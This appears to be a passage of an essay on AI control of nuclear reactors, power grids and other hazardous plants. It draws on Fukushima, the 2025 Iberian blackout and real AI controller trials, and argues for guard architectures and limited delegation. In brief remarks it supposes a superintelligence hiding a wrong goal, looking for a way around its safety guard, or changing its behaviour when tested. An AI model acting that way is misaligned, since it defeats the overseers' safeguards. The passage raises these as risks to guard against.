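The evidence on tsunamis was good. Geologists had mapped sand that a tsunami left far inland near Sendai in 869. In 2002 a Japanese government panel warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench. TEPCO got its 2008 figure by applying that warning to its own site, but its managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. The Onagawa power station was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high, but it stood nearly 15 metres above the sea and its reactors shut down safely.

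Such tsunamis were also frequent enough to matter. If one comes about once in 1,000 years and nearly always melts a core, tsunamis alone would cause core melts at ten times the objective of one in 10,000 years.

The earthquake itself comes closest to an epistemic accident. Seismologists had a theory linking the size of the largest earthquakes to the age and speed of the plates, and it seemed to rule out a magnitude 9 there. But the 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted the theory, so a superintelligence reading the literature in 2010 should have given it much less weight than it had in most Japanese hazard maps.

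Fukushima supports the view that a superintelligence could find what others leave out, with the large reservation that someone must also act on what it finds. TEPCO had the most important number three years before the accident and did not act on it. An AI that ran the reactors but had no say over the budget for sea walls could have produced the same number and been ignored too. On the day of the accident, an AI might have realised within minutes that reactor 1 had lost its cooling, but it would still have needed working gauges, power for its own computers and a way to pump water.

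### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by overvoltage (excessively high voltage).

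Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid that builds up electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage.

According to Power Magazine's timeline, power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth in the half hour before the collapse. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. From 12:32:00, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57, protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. By 12:33:18, plants supplying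 another 1,655 megawatts had also disconnected, as each loss raised the voltage and triggered the next.

The emergency system worked as designed but didn't help. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. Here the problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further. Like Chernobyl's shutdown system, the equipment was designed for a different fault from the one that occurred.

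| Omitted factor | Did anyone know? | Could existing data have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage (435 kilovolts) and the level at which generators could disconnect (435 or 440) | Yes. Both were in written rules | Yes |
| Solar and wind plants absorbing less reactive power as their output fell | Yes. The rules required it | Yes |
| Conventional plants giving less voltage support than required | Probably not in full | Yes, from output records |
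| Voltage instability in the preceding days and months | Yes. Technicians and companies had reported it | Yes, with the right measure |
| Generators set to disconnect too early | The grid operator apparently did not | Only by inspecting the settings |
| Rooftop solar systems switching off together | Grid operators could not see them | Partly, from manufacturers' data |
| Why some generators disconnected before the collapse | No | No. Their owners had no fault records |

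Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, attributed the blackout to an accumulation of circumstances far beyond the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single major component. That is true of the collapse, but the first four rows describe conditions that existed before any component failed. A system that compared the rules on grid voltage and generator disconnection would have found almost no margin between them.

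Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) reports that technicians noticed irregularities as early as January 2025. Rouco's *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (2026) shows that voltages swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April. Someone looking at a plain chart of the voltage could miss the problem because the levels mostly stayed within their limits, but a measure of how fast the voltage was changing made it obvious. The last value Rouco calculated for 28 April was 70 kilovolts a minute.

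Rouco also reconstructed the grid as it stood at 12:30 and simulated what would happen as generators dropped out. At one substation near Seville, voltage would have become uncontrollable after the loss of 1,268 megawatts of generation, less than the grid was about to lose. With five gas-fired units running in Andalusia, as on 30 April, that margin would have been 2,758 megawatts. The work began as a study for Endesa and Iberdrola, which own power plants and stood to benefit if the grid operator was blamed. ENTSO-E's panel found fault with the generators too. Even so, the simulation used data that existed before the blackout, and a superintelligence could have run it in time.

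A superintelligent system would have had more trouble with the bottom of the table. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had kept no fault records. Many events happened so close together, and were timed by such poorly synchronised clocks, that the panel could not establish their exact order. It also warned that its list of events might be incomplete. A cleverer analyst could infer some of the missing information from nearby instruments, but the rest would have required someone to install recorders beforehand.

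Most of the omissions in both cases were therefore knowable, which supports the claim that a superintelligence would find much of what people miss, but less strongly than a count of rows suggests. Investigators can list only the factors they discovered, so the tables leave out any that are still unknown. It is also easier to pick out the important warnings in hindsight. TEPCO and Red Eléctrica had many other concerns on file, most of which led to nothing, and the AI would have had to rank them. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato, 2026) traces the first alarm to 31 January. An operator who treated every such episode as the start of a blackout would have been wrong several times before 28 April.

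### A controller smaller than its world

There are also theoretical reasons to expect that a controller's model will always leave something out. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by the AI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, points out that an agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete copy of it. This argument depends only on the agent's limited size, whereas Wolpert's theorems rule out certain answers even for a device of unlimited size. A cubic centimetre of steel has about 8.5 × 10²² atoms, so no computer could record the position of every atom in a single bolt, let alone in a power station.

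The usual guarantees that a reasoner will approach the truth as it gathers evidence apply only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Suppose a controller has two models of a pump, one in which it fails on one start in 10 and one in which it fails on one in 100. In reality a part is wearing out, and the pump will start perfectly 999 times and then break. After 500 successful starts, the evidence favours the second model over the first by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. The controller is now practically certain of the second model, which is wrong, and the pump has shown no sign that it will break.

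A superintelligence would have a model that includes wear, and thousands of others, but the same thing could happen with anything they all left out.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can never learn the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep updating them. Faster computers don't necessarily close the gap, because other agents in the world get faster computers too.

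The size argument proves that any model omits something, but not that it omits anything important. Most atoms in a bolt make no difference to whether it holds, and Fermi ran his reactor safely without tracking individual neutrons. The controller of a fenced plant with well-measured materials may need only a tiny part of the information in the plant. The exceptions are processes in which something small grows, such as a crack that starts between two grains of metal. Engineers handle these processes with statistics and regular inspection, and a superintelligence would presumably do the same.

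The argument is much stronger for people and machines that respond to the controller. If an AI's model of a grid is wrong in only one situation in a million, that situation will rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can look for it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues tested a learning system against deliberately chosen disturbances and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have exposed. Traders also respond to the controller, though without meaning harm. Power Magazine lists fast changes in output, driven by electricity-market schedules, among the causes of the Iberian blackout. If an AI controller made such changes more or less profitable, traders would change their behaviour, and the controller's record of that behaviour would become out of date.

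### Noticing the unfamiliar and retreating

A controller that can't list everything its model leaves out might still detect that something is wrong and switch to a safer state. The simplest way is to compare its predictions with what happens. If all its models start to predict badly, they are probably all missing something. It can also check whether the current situation resembles any it has seen, or whether the predictions of models built in different ways have begun to diverge.

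Even a crude check would have found something odd on the day of the Iberian blackout. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, which Rouco quotes, only 11 thermal generating units were connected at 12:30, a number not recorded on any other day of the year. But new extremes are common. If the number of units had varied at random from day to day, about five days between 1 January and 28 April would have set a new low.

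False alarms are a serious problem for any such check. Suppose an AI checks a plant once a minute and wrongly decides that conditions are unfamiliar only once in 100,000 checks. That produces about five false alarms a year. If a new and dangerous condition arises once a century, and the AI always catches it, there will be about 500 false alarms for each real one. Either the AI retreats unnecessarily five times a year, or someone teaches it to ignore most of its alarms. A superintelligence could do better by investigating each alarm before acting, if it had time.

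In Spain, the controller would have had 78 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the point where the collapse could not be stopped. At Fukushima, it would have had about 50 minutes between the earthquake and the tsunami's arrival. With the worn pump, it would have had no warning, because every prediction was right until the part broke. Similarly, the good overall scores of the weather model trained without strong cyclones did not show that it would fail on them.

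The controller also needs a safe state to fall back on. A reactor can shut down, though it still needs cooling, but a grid has no equivalent because shutting it down is the failure the controller is meant to prevent. A fallback can also be wrong for the same reason as the original plan. On 28 April, the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to reduce swings in power. It worked, but it left the grid closer to a failure that the procedure did not cover.

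A fallback that adds safety margin is less likely to go wrong in this way, because it can help against several faults at once, including undiagnosed ones. Rouco reports that the minimum number of gas-fired units connected in Andalusia changed significantly after the blackout, and that the rapid voltage changes had disappeared by 5 May. ENTSO-E's panel did not publish its final report on the causes until ten months later.

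## What AI has done when given control of real plants

Since 2018 Google has used AI to control cooling in its data centres. Before that, DeepMind's AI only recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which operators could accept or ignore. In August 2018 DeepMind announced that the AI now chose the settings itself. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures, and picked the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. It ruled out any option whose effects it could not predict confidently.

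The data centre's local control system still checked every command against limits the operators had set, and the operators could return to the ordinary automatic rules at any time. DeepMind put the saving in cooling energy at about 12 per cent at first and about 30 per cent after nine months, as the AI gathered more data. In 2022 DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live tests of a similar system at two other sites, run with the building-controls company Trane Technologies.

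An overheated data centre can cost a company a lot of money, but it is not a hazardous plant. A chemical works is.

### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

In early 2022, the Japanese control-equipment maker Yokogawa let an AI control a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The column separates liquids by their boiling points. The AI adjusted valves to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. These aims conflict, and the available heat changes with the weather. Ordinary control loops could not manage both aims, so operators had been working the valves by hand.

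The AI kept the product within specification for the whole period. Yokogawa had trained it on a simulator of the plant, and the operators and the existing control system stayed in place throughout. In 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the AI permanently after it had run for nearly another year. The companies reported about 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control. Yokogawa has since installed several such controllers at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

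This is good evidence that a learned controller can do a difficult regulating job better than people can by hand, though the figures come from the companies that sell and use it. It is weak evidence about rare failures, because by the 3/n rule, 35 days without a failure can't rule out a rate of one every 12 days. The permanent installation is more persuasive, because a company that lost product every two weeks would have gone back to manual control.

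### Holding a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Disturbances in the plasma can grow in thousandths of a second, so nobody can control it by hand.

Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* in 2022 that a single neural network had controlled the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, which normally takes several separately designed controllers. It had learned entirely in a simulator, through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for good results). On the real machine it held plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once, in experiments lasting a couple of seconds at most. The researchers had designed the scoring to keep the network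 away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. DeepMind later made the method more accurate, and in 2025 it began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a larger tokamak.

Other groups have tried learned controllers on bigger machines. *Controller with Integrated Machine Learning Tweaks Fusion Plasmas in Real Time*, from the Department of Energy, describes one that adjusted magnetic fields on two tokamaks, DIII-D in San Diego and KSTAR in South Korea, to prevent bursts of energy that can damage the machines. Operators had previously relied on preprogrammed responses. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that most such tools were stand-alone demonstrations. Researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory therefore built PACMAN, a system that runs many learned models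 together, and tested it on DIII-D.

gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, reports that PACMAN completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while an attentive human operator takes seconds to respond. It collects and checks the measurements, predicts what the plasma will do, calculates commands, and finally resolves any conflicts between commands and enforces the hardware limits. In one of five experiments, a reinforcement-learning controller took complete charge of the heating systems. In another, a model predicted a tearing mode, an instability that damages the plasma's confinement, about 200 milliseconds ahead. That gave PACMAN ten cycles to change the plasma, whereas conventional controllers detect a tearing mode only after it has started. Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, gives a warning time of more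 than 500 milliseconds for a newer predictor.

When a controller changes the plasma to prevent a predicted instability, it is hard to confirm that the prediction was right. If no instability appears, the change may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Telling these possibilities apart requires repeated comparisons with similar plasmas that the controller leaves alone.

PACMAN has complete control of the heating only in a limited sense. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes three levels of software, with PACMAN at the top. PACMAN can request an amount of heating power, but the middle level can reject the request, and the lowest level works out the commands to the hardware. A controller does not run if a sensor it needs has failed.

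The researchers can also tolerate failure. If they lose control of the plasma, the experiment ends, and although a bad loss can damage the machine, there is no chain reaction to stop and no core to melt. Installing PACMAN's first model took months, but the second took a couple of days, and gHale quotes Rothstein as saying that the team could now retrain a model and install it a week later. Replacing models that quickly is excellent for research, but the controller of a power reactor would need a record much longer than a week.

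### A research reactor in Indiana

The closest thing to AI control of a fission reactor took place at PUR-1, a research reactor beneath Purdue University's campus in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (13 July 2026) reports that computers in Idaho adjusted PUR-1's power in real time from about 2,000 kilometres away. The link ran partly through a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

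PUR-1 is a tiny reactor, and Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares its output to the power that ten microwave ovens use. POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* rates it at 12 kilowatts of heat, though it ran at 1 kilowatt. Chernobyl's reactor produced about 270,000 times PUR-1's rated heat at full output. The researchers chose PUR-1 because it is the only reactor in the United States with entirely digital controls.

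In the first stage of the test, an ordinary digital control loop adjusted the power without AI. In the second, the team added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system reduced small fluctuations and held the power steady, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The announcement doesn't give the test's duration or separate results for each stage, so it doesn't show whether the learned controller did better than the ordinary loop.

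*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how little the AI could control. Readings leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link that cannot carry commands back. The AI's commands go to separate test equipment in the reactor pool, which moves a single extra rod containing indium foil. That rod has a small effect on the chain reaction, and moving it in the worst possible way would have caused only a nuisance. The reactor's own control system operates its three real control rods and shuts the reactor down automatically if certain readings go too high, according to Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*.

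The paper also reports how well the AI's model matches the reactor. PUR-1's "digital twin" is a simulation that updates itself continually from the reactor's sensors. Detailed physics simulations took about two hours per case, or 18 minutes after tuning, which is far too slow for a reactor whose controls update every second. So the researchers trained a fast neural network on about 2,500 simulations to predict how neutrons are distributed through the core. Its predictions differed from the simulation by 3.6 per cent on average, and from measurements taken with gold foils in the reactor by 17.8 per cent. The foils covered only some positions at the edge of the core, but testing against the simulation alone would have made the network look much more accurate than it was.

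The twin's estimates of reactor power differed from the instrument readings by an average of 9.2 per cent over two full cycles of raising and lowering the power. The 99 per cent accuracy reported in Purdue's release was for an algorithm that predicted a single indicator of how steadily the reactor was producing power. Feedback can correct for an error of 9 per cent, but an AI that planned an hour of rod movements in advance could go badly wrong. Theos and colleagues also warn that models trained on historical or simulated data become unreliable once the reactor moves outside the conditions in those data.

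The reactor's associate director, Stylianos Chatzidakis, set out a more ambitious design in slides for a Department of Energy programme. In Chatzidakis (2026), the AI chooses an action in four steps:

1. A classifier works out what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power.
2. Fixed rules limit which actions the AI may consider.
3. A neural network forecasts what would follow from each remaining action.
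4. A scoring program throws out any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest.

The check in the last step depends on the forecast in the third. If the network fails to predict that an action is dangerous, the check will approve it. The fixed rules and an automatic shutdown that responds to the reactor's actual condition don't have this weakness. Chatzidakis has tested the design against false sensor readings like those an attacker might inject, and notes that a shortage of data on abnormal conditions can limit how well such systems detect trouble.

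### Power reactors

The US government wants to go much further. The stated aim of Idaho National Laboratory's three-year, $60 million Prometheus project is an AI-driven reactor. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a $60 million partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork. This may be the same $60 million. These are still plans, and the main experimental result behind them so far is from PUR-1.

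IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that commercial nuclear stations in the United States use AI to handle documents and give it no access to the controls. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, staff use a generative AI system to search the station's enormous collection of technical records. A search tool can still contribute to an accident by returning an outdated procedure, but only if someone reads the procedure and acts on it.

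Analogue controls are part of the reason, along with caution. Purdue University notes that digital technology at other American reactors is mostly limited to the sensors. An AI can't turn an analogue dial, so a utility would have to replace much of the control room before an AI could control an existing reactor. New small reactors will probably have digital controls from the start. Chatzidakis suggests that staff in one room could monitor a whole fleet of them from thousands of kilometres away, which would save money. But if one AI controlled the fleet, a fault in it would be a common-cause failure affecting every reactor.

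### Grids and reactors in simulators

Researchers have tested riskier kinds of control in simulators, where a blackout or a meltdown harms no one. France's grid operator, RTE, has run competitions since 2019 in which AI agents keep a simulated power network running while demand changes and lines fail. The agents can reroute power by changing how lines connect at substations. Human dispatchers do this sparingly because there are so many possible combinations.

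The best agents do well on the networks their developers prepared them for. But Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, who built the benchmark RL2Grid (2025) with grid operators, found that standard reinforcement-learning methods struggle with a grid's complicated dynamics, distant goals and hard physical limits. They concluded that real systems need new methods. A high score can also be less impressive than it sounds, since an agent that got through 99 of every 100 simulated weeks would black out a real grid about once every two years.

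Work on reactors is at a similar stage. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for a supervisor that accounts for equipment wear when deciding how to run a reactor and schedule maintenance. This task is closer to what a utility would want from a superintelligence than holding one quantity steady. The reactor, which would be cooled by molten fluoride salt, is only a concept, so the results depend on a model that nobody can yet compare with an operating plant.

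Language models seem better suited to an operator's broader duties because they can read procedures and alarm lists. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) argues that this ability makes them easy to overrate. Someone who asks a model how far to move a control rod may get a plausible number, but a reactor responds to a series of movements, each of which changes the conditions for the next. The paper objects that such models rely on what they learned in training, whereas reactor control must treat current sensor readings and safety margins as hard constraints.

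Small error rates add up over a long procedure. A language model that takes the right step 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a 100-step procedure without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. That need not be disastrous if the model notices and corrects its mistakes, as human operators usually do. A trial that reported only the share of correct steps would leave out the more important figure, how often the model recovered.

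### What stood behind the AI

The table covers the trials on real equipment, with the American commercial fleet for comparison.

| Plant | Task | Authority | Duration | Result | If the AI failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Reduce energy for cooling | Settings of cooling equipment, every five minutes | Continuous use | About 30 per cent saved after nine months | Local controls checked each command, and operators could take over |
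| TCV tokamak, 2022 | Hold a plasma in a chosen shape | Voltages of all 19 coils | A couple of seconds at most per experiment | Held several shapes, including two plasmas at once | The plasma was lost and the experiment ended |
| JSR chemical plant, 2022 | Keep a distillation column steady and use waste heat | Valves on one column | 35 days, later permanent | Product stayed within specification | Operators and the existing control system |
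| DIII-D tokamak, reported 2025–26 | Steer heating and prevent instabilities | Requests to heating and other systems | Seconds per experiment | Five successful experiments | Lower-level software could refuse requests, and hardware limits applied |
| PUR-1 reactor, 2026 | Hold power steady | One extra rod | Not announced | Smaller fluctuations in power | The reactor's own rods and automatic shutdown |
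| US commercial reactors, 2026 | Handle documents | None over controls | Continuous use | No record of control | Staff decide what to do |

Learned controllers regulated all five real systems well, although the physics of these plants has little in common. This is strong evidence for the third position, that a controller can do useful work with partial knowledge if it stays within conditions its designers understand. In most cases, simpler equipment was also in place to prevent the AI from causing serious harm.

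For that reason, the good results are evidence about the AI and the other layers together, and can't all be credited to the AI. The AI at a plant may never have given a dangerous command, or it may have given several that something else blocked. Developers could help settle this by publishing how often the other layers refused or overrode a command, and why. An AI with no refusals in a million commands would deserve more confidence than one with a thousand refusals in the same number, even if neither had caused an accident.

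The controllers were also much simpler than a superintelligence. The main method for installing learned models on DIII-D limited each model file to about 3 megabytes. A network of that size, trained to steer a plasma, won't work out that researchers are testing it and change its behaviour, so its good record can't ease the concern that a far more capable system might. The record does suggest that a plant owner could get much of the benefit of AI control from small, specialised networks without that risk.

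The evidence is weakest for emergencies. PACMAN's rule that a controller should not run without its essential sensors makes sense in a tokamak, because the experiment can be stopped. At Fukushima, the flood cut the power to the gauges at two reactors, and an AI following that rule would have switched off just when the crew most needed help. Without the rule, it would have had to act on guesses about the state of the core, and none of these trials tested whether an AI can do that safely.

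Researchers can't fully close this gap with a better trial, because any emergency they design for a test is one that somebody has foreseen. They could narrow it by having a separate team invent faults and keep them secret from the AI's developers. PUR-1 would be a good place to start, since a mistake there would do little harm, but its small core and naturally circulating water can't reproduce most of what goes wrong in a power station.

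## How much control to delegate, and on what conditions

In the trials of AI on real plants, the AI couldn't run an emergency alone or switch off the safeguards that would stop a bad command. Those powers stayed with people or simpler equipment. A utility that buys a superintelligence has to decide whether to give it those powers, and it can decide separately for each job in the plant.

### Four degrees of authority

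| Degree | What the AI can do | What can stop a mistake | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend actions to the crew | The crew, if they can judge the advice | The crew's judgement |
| Routine regulation | Move valves and rods within fixed limits | Separate equipment that enforces the limits | The limits and that equipment |
| Emergency decisions | Choose and carry out the response to an accident | Whatever still works, and people if there is time | The AI's grasp of a situation nobody has rehearsed |
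| Override | Block or change the protection system | Only the physics of the plant | The AI's knowledge and its goals |

The IAEA's *Considerations for deploying artificial intelligence applications in the nuclear power industry* (2025) describes giving an AI more authority in stages. The AI first makes recommendations while the crew runs the plant as usual. It then takes on tasks under supervision, and may eventually operate without people if it performs well enough.

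Expanding an AI's authority gradually is a sensible way to catch ordinary incompetence. It works less well for deciding whether to grant emergency authority, because ten years of setting pump speeds well is little evidence of how an AI would handle an emergency. It would also eventually give full authority to an AI that was hiding a wrong goal.

### Designs that leave less to trust

Engineers can design a plant so that its safety depends less on the controller's choices. On 3 April 1986, a team in Idaho ran an experimental reactor, EBR-II, at full power, disabled its automatic shutdown and cut the power to its main cooling pumps. The liquid sodium around the core got hotter, the core's metal parts expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away by itself. Later that day the team restarted the reactor and stopped removing heat from the sodium, with the same result. Neither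 test damaged the fuel.

Passive safety means relying on effects like these, or on gravity and natural circulation, instead of pumps, electricity and commands. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, has a water tank above its containment that can cool the building for three days without pumps or operators. An AI in charge of EBR-II's pumps could not have stopped the metal from expanding, though it might have caused trouble in other ways, such as pulling out control rods.

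Passive equipment often still depends on a valve. At Fukushima, reactor 1 had a cooling device that needed no pump, but its valves closed when their control power failed. Natural circulation is also weaker than pumped flow, so trapped gas can stop it more easily. Grids have less passive protection than reactors. The heavy rotors of conventional generators slow any change in frequency for a few seconds, but solar panels and batteries do this only if someone programs them to.

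Defence in depth means putting several barriers between a fault and a disaster. It works much less well if one AI controls two of the barriers, because a single bad decision can then defeat both. An owner should never give one AI control of two barriers that are meant to back each other up.

That authority can be indirect. An AI that schedules maintenance for both backup diesel generators could disable them both, even with no access to the controls. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, gives a milder example. An AI decides that a turbine needs less maintenance, the turbine trips more often, and each trip puts a demand on the reactor's safety systems.

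### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the Simplex architecture as a general way to use a component that nobody can verify. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof that it works and a fast one without a proof. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

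Commands to a physical plant are harder to check, because often nobody knows the right answer. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still recover if the plant carried out the command, so the guard checks that instead. If recovery is possible, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

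For example, a hypothetical chemical reactor must not exceed 200°C, and its temperature can rise by up to 6 degrees a minute. The simple controller turns the cooling fully on, but the cooling takes two minutes to have any effect. If the guard checks the temperature once a minute, it has to act at 182°C, because the reactor could warm by 6 degrees before the next check and by another 12 before the cooling works. A guard that checked every ten seconds could wait until 187°C. A superintelligence might know how to run the reactor safely at 195°C, but either guard would prevent it from doing so, and the owner would lose that benefit.

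According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Sha's main finding about reliability is that a simple, reliable core matters more than how much a system's components differ. By that reasoning, a plain temperature switch would be a better backup for an AI than a second AI.

Sha attaches three conditions. The complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must always run in time and keep working through every fault the designers assumed could happen. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the guard needs inputs it can trust. If an AI cleans up the sensor data before they reach the guard, the guard can be no more reliable than the AI. These conditions are harder to meet with a superintelligence, because designers usually plan for random faults, and a superintelligence might look for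 a way around the guard.

Switching between the AI and the trusted system can also cause problems. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), which applies the arrangement to communication networks, warns that the switch has to be fast and smooth. In a plant, a guard that kept switching back and forth could disturb the process it was protecting.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby make the general case for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers have traditionally approved a critical component only when they understood its behaviour almost completely, which they can't do with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of them built and checked by conventional methods. The alternative is to try to establish that the AI itself is trustworthy, and they accept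 that many applications need some of both. For instance, a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which also requires AI.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Bloomfield co-wrote, advises leaving AI out of the guards so that engineers can still verify them. This advice is easier to follow for reactors than for grids. A reactor guard can detect many dangerous conditions from pressure, temperature and a neutron count, but whether it is safe to disconnect a generator from a grid depends on what is happening hundreds of kilometres away. In the Iberian blackout, the protective equipment made the overvoltage worse.

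A guard also fails if it relies on the same wrong assumption as the AI. Radiation slowly raises the temperature below which a reactor vessel's steel is brittle. Suppose everyone believes a vessel can safely be cooled quickly to 50°C, but the true limit has risen to 80°C. The AI quickly cools it to 60°C, the guard allows this, and the vessel cracks, although the AI and the guard both worked as designed. The owner might be tempted to have the AI calculate the guard's limits, because it is the best engineer available, but then the two would almost certainly share the mistake. As a partial remedy, reactor operators already keep samples of the same steel inside the vessel and break some from time to time to measure how brittle the steel has become.

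So a guard still needs evidence from outside itself. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) similarly concludes that monitoring AI agents as they run is a necessary layer, but that most research describes isolated safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements, simulations and audit records.

### People as the fallback

Most plans rely on the crew to take over if the equipment fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a weak plan in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Those tasks include taking over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, even though the operators have had less practice. People are also bad at watching a process that rarely goes wrong, and their attention fades within about half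 an hour.

Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy has estimated that AI could reduce the human share of running a nuclear plant to 5 per cent, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering publisher. If Bainbridge is right, that 5 per cent would be the hardest part of the job. If a plant needed a person to take over once in 20 years, and each operator was on duty a fifth of the time, only about one operator in four would have to take over in a 30-year career.

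Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator, though she pointed out that a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults. Regular manual running need not reduce safety much. If the yearly risk of an accident is one in 10,000 under human control and one in 100,000 under AI control, running the plant by hand one day in 30 raises the combined risk only from 1 to 1.3 in 100,000.

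Bainbridge also identified the problem of checking a system's decisions, which practice wouldn't solve. A supervisor who can't judge an AI's decision could still check simpler things, such as whether the temperature is within limits. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends training staff to verify AI output against other sources, including separate sensors and their own senses.

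Supervisors may also stop checking. The three nuclear regulators warn that a crew can become complacent about an AI that usually works well, and the IAEA notes that a person who accepts every recommendation isn't acting as a backstop. An owner could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless recommendation and counting how often the crew catches it.

### One AI in a hundred plants

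Keeping people in charge also carries risks. Human mistakes contributed to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and a company that refuses a better controller accepts accidents that the controller would have prevented. Similarly, the three nuclear regulators say that when an AI handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box, the benefit of keeping workers away from radiation may far outweigh the risk that the AI damages the box.

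An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how hard the choice can be. A company has 100 plants, and with human operators each plant has a one in 10,000 chance of an accident each year. One AI could run them all. If its model of the plants is right, the chance falls to one in 100,000. If the model is wrong, the chance rises to one in 100. The company thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. Averaging over both cases, as Ord and colleagues do for flawed analyses, gives a yearly risk per plant of

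(0.99 × 1/100,000) + (0.01 × 1/100) ≈ 1.1 in 10,000

This is almost the same as the human rate, but the accidents would be distributed very differently. Human crews would cause about one accident a century across the fleet. The AI would cause one every 1,000 years if its model was right and about one every year if it was wrong, because all 100 plants would share the error, a common-cause failure across the whole industry.

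Over ten years, the human crews would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one accident, compared with about 2 per cent for the AI. But the chance of five or more accidents would be about one in 13 million with the crews and one in 100 with the AI. A company that cared only about the average number of accidents would have little reason to prefer either. A government that could cope with one accident but not five would prefer the crews.

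If each plant had an independently built AI with the same 1 per cent chance of error, the average would not change, but typically only one plant would have a wrong model. In practice the AIs' errors would be only partly independent.

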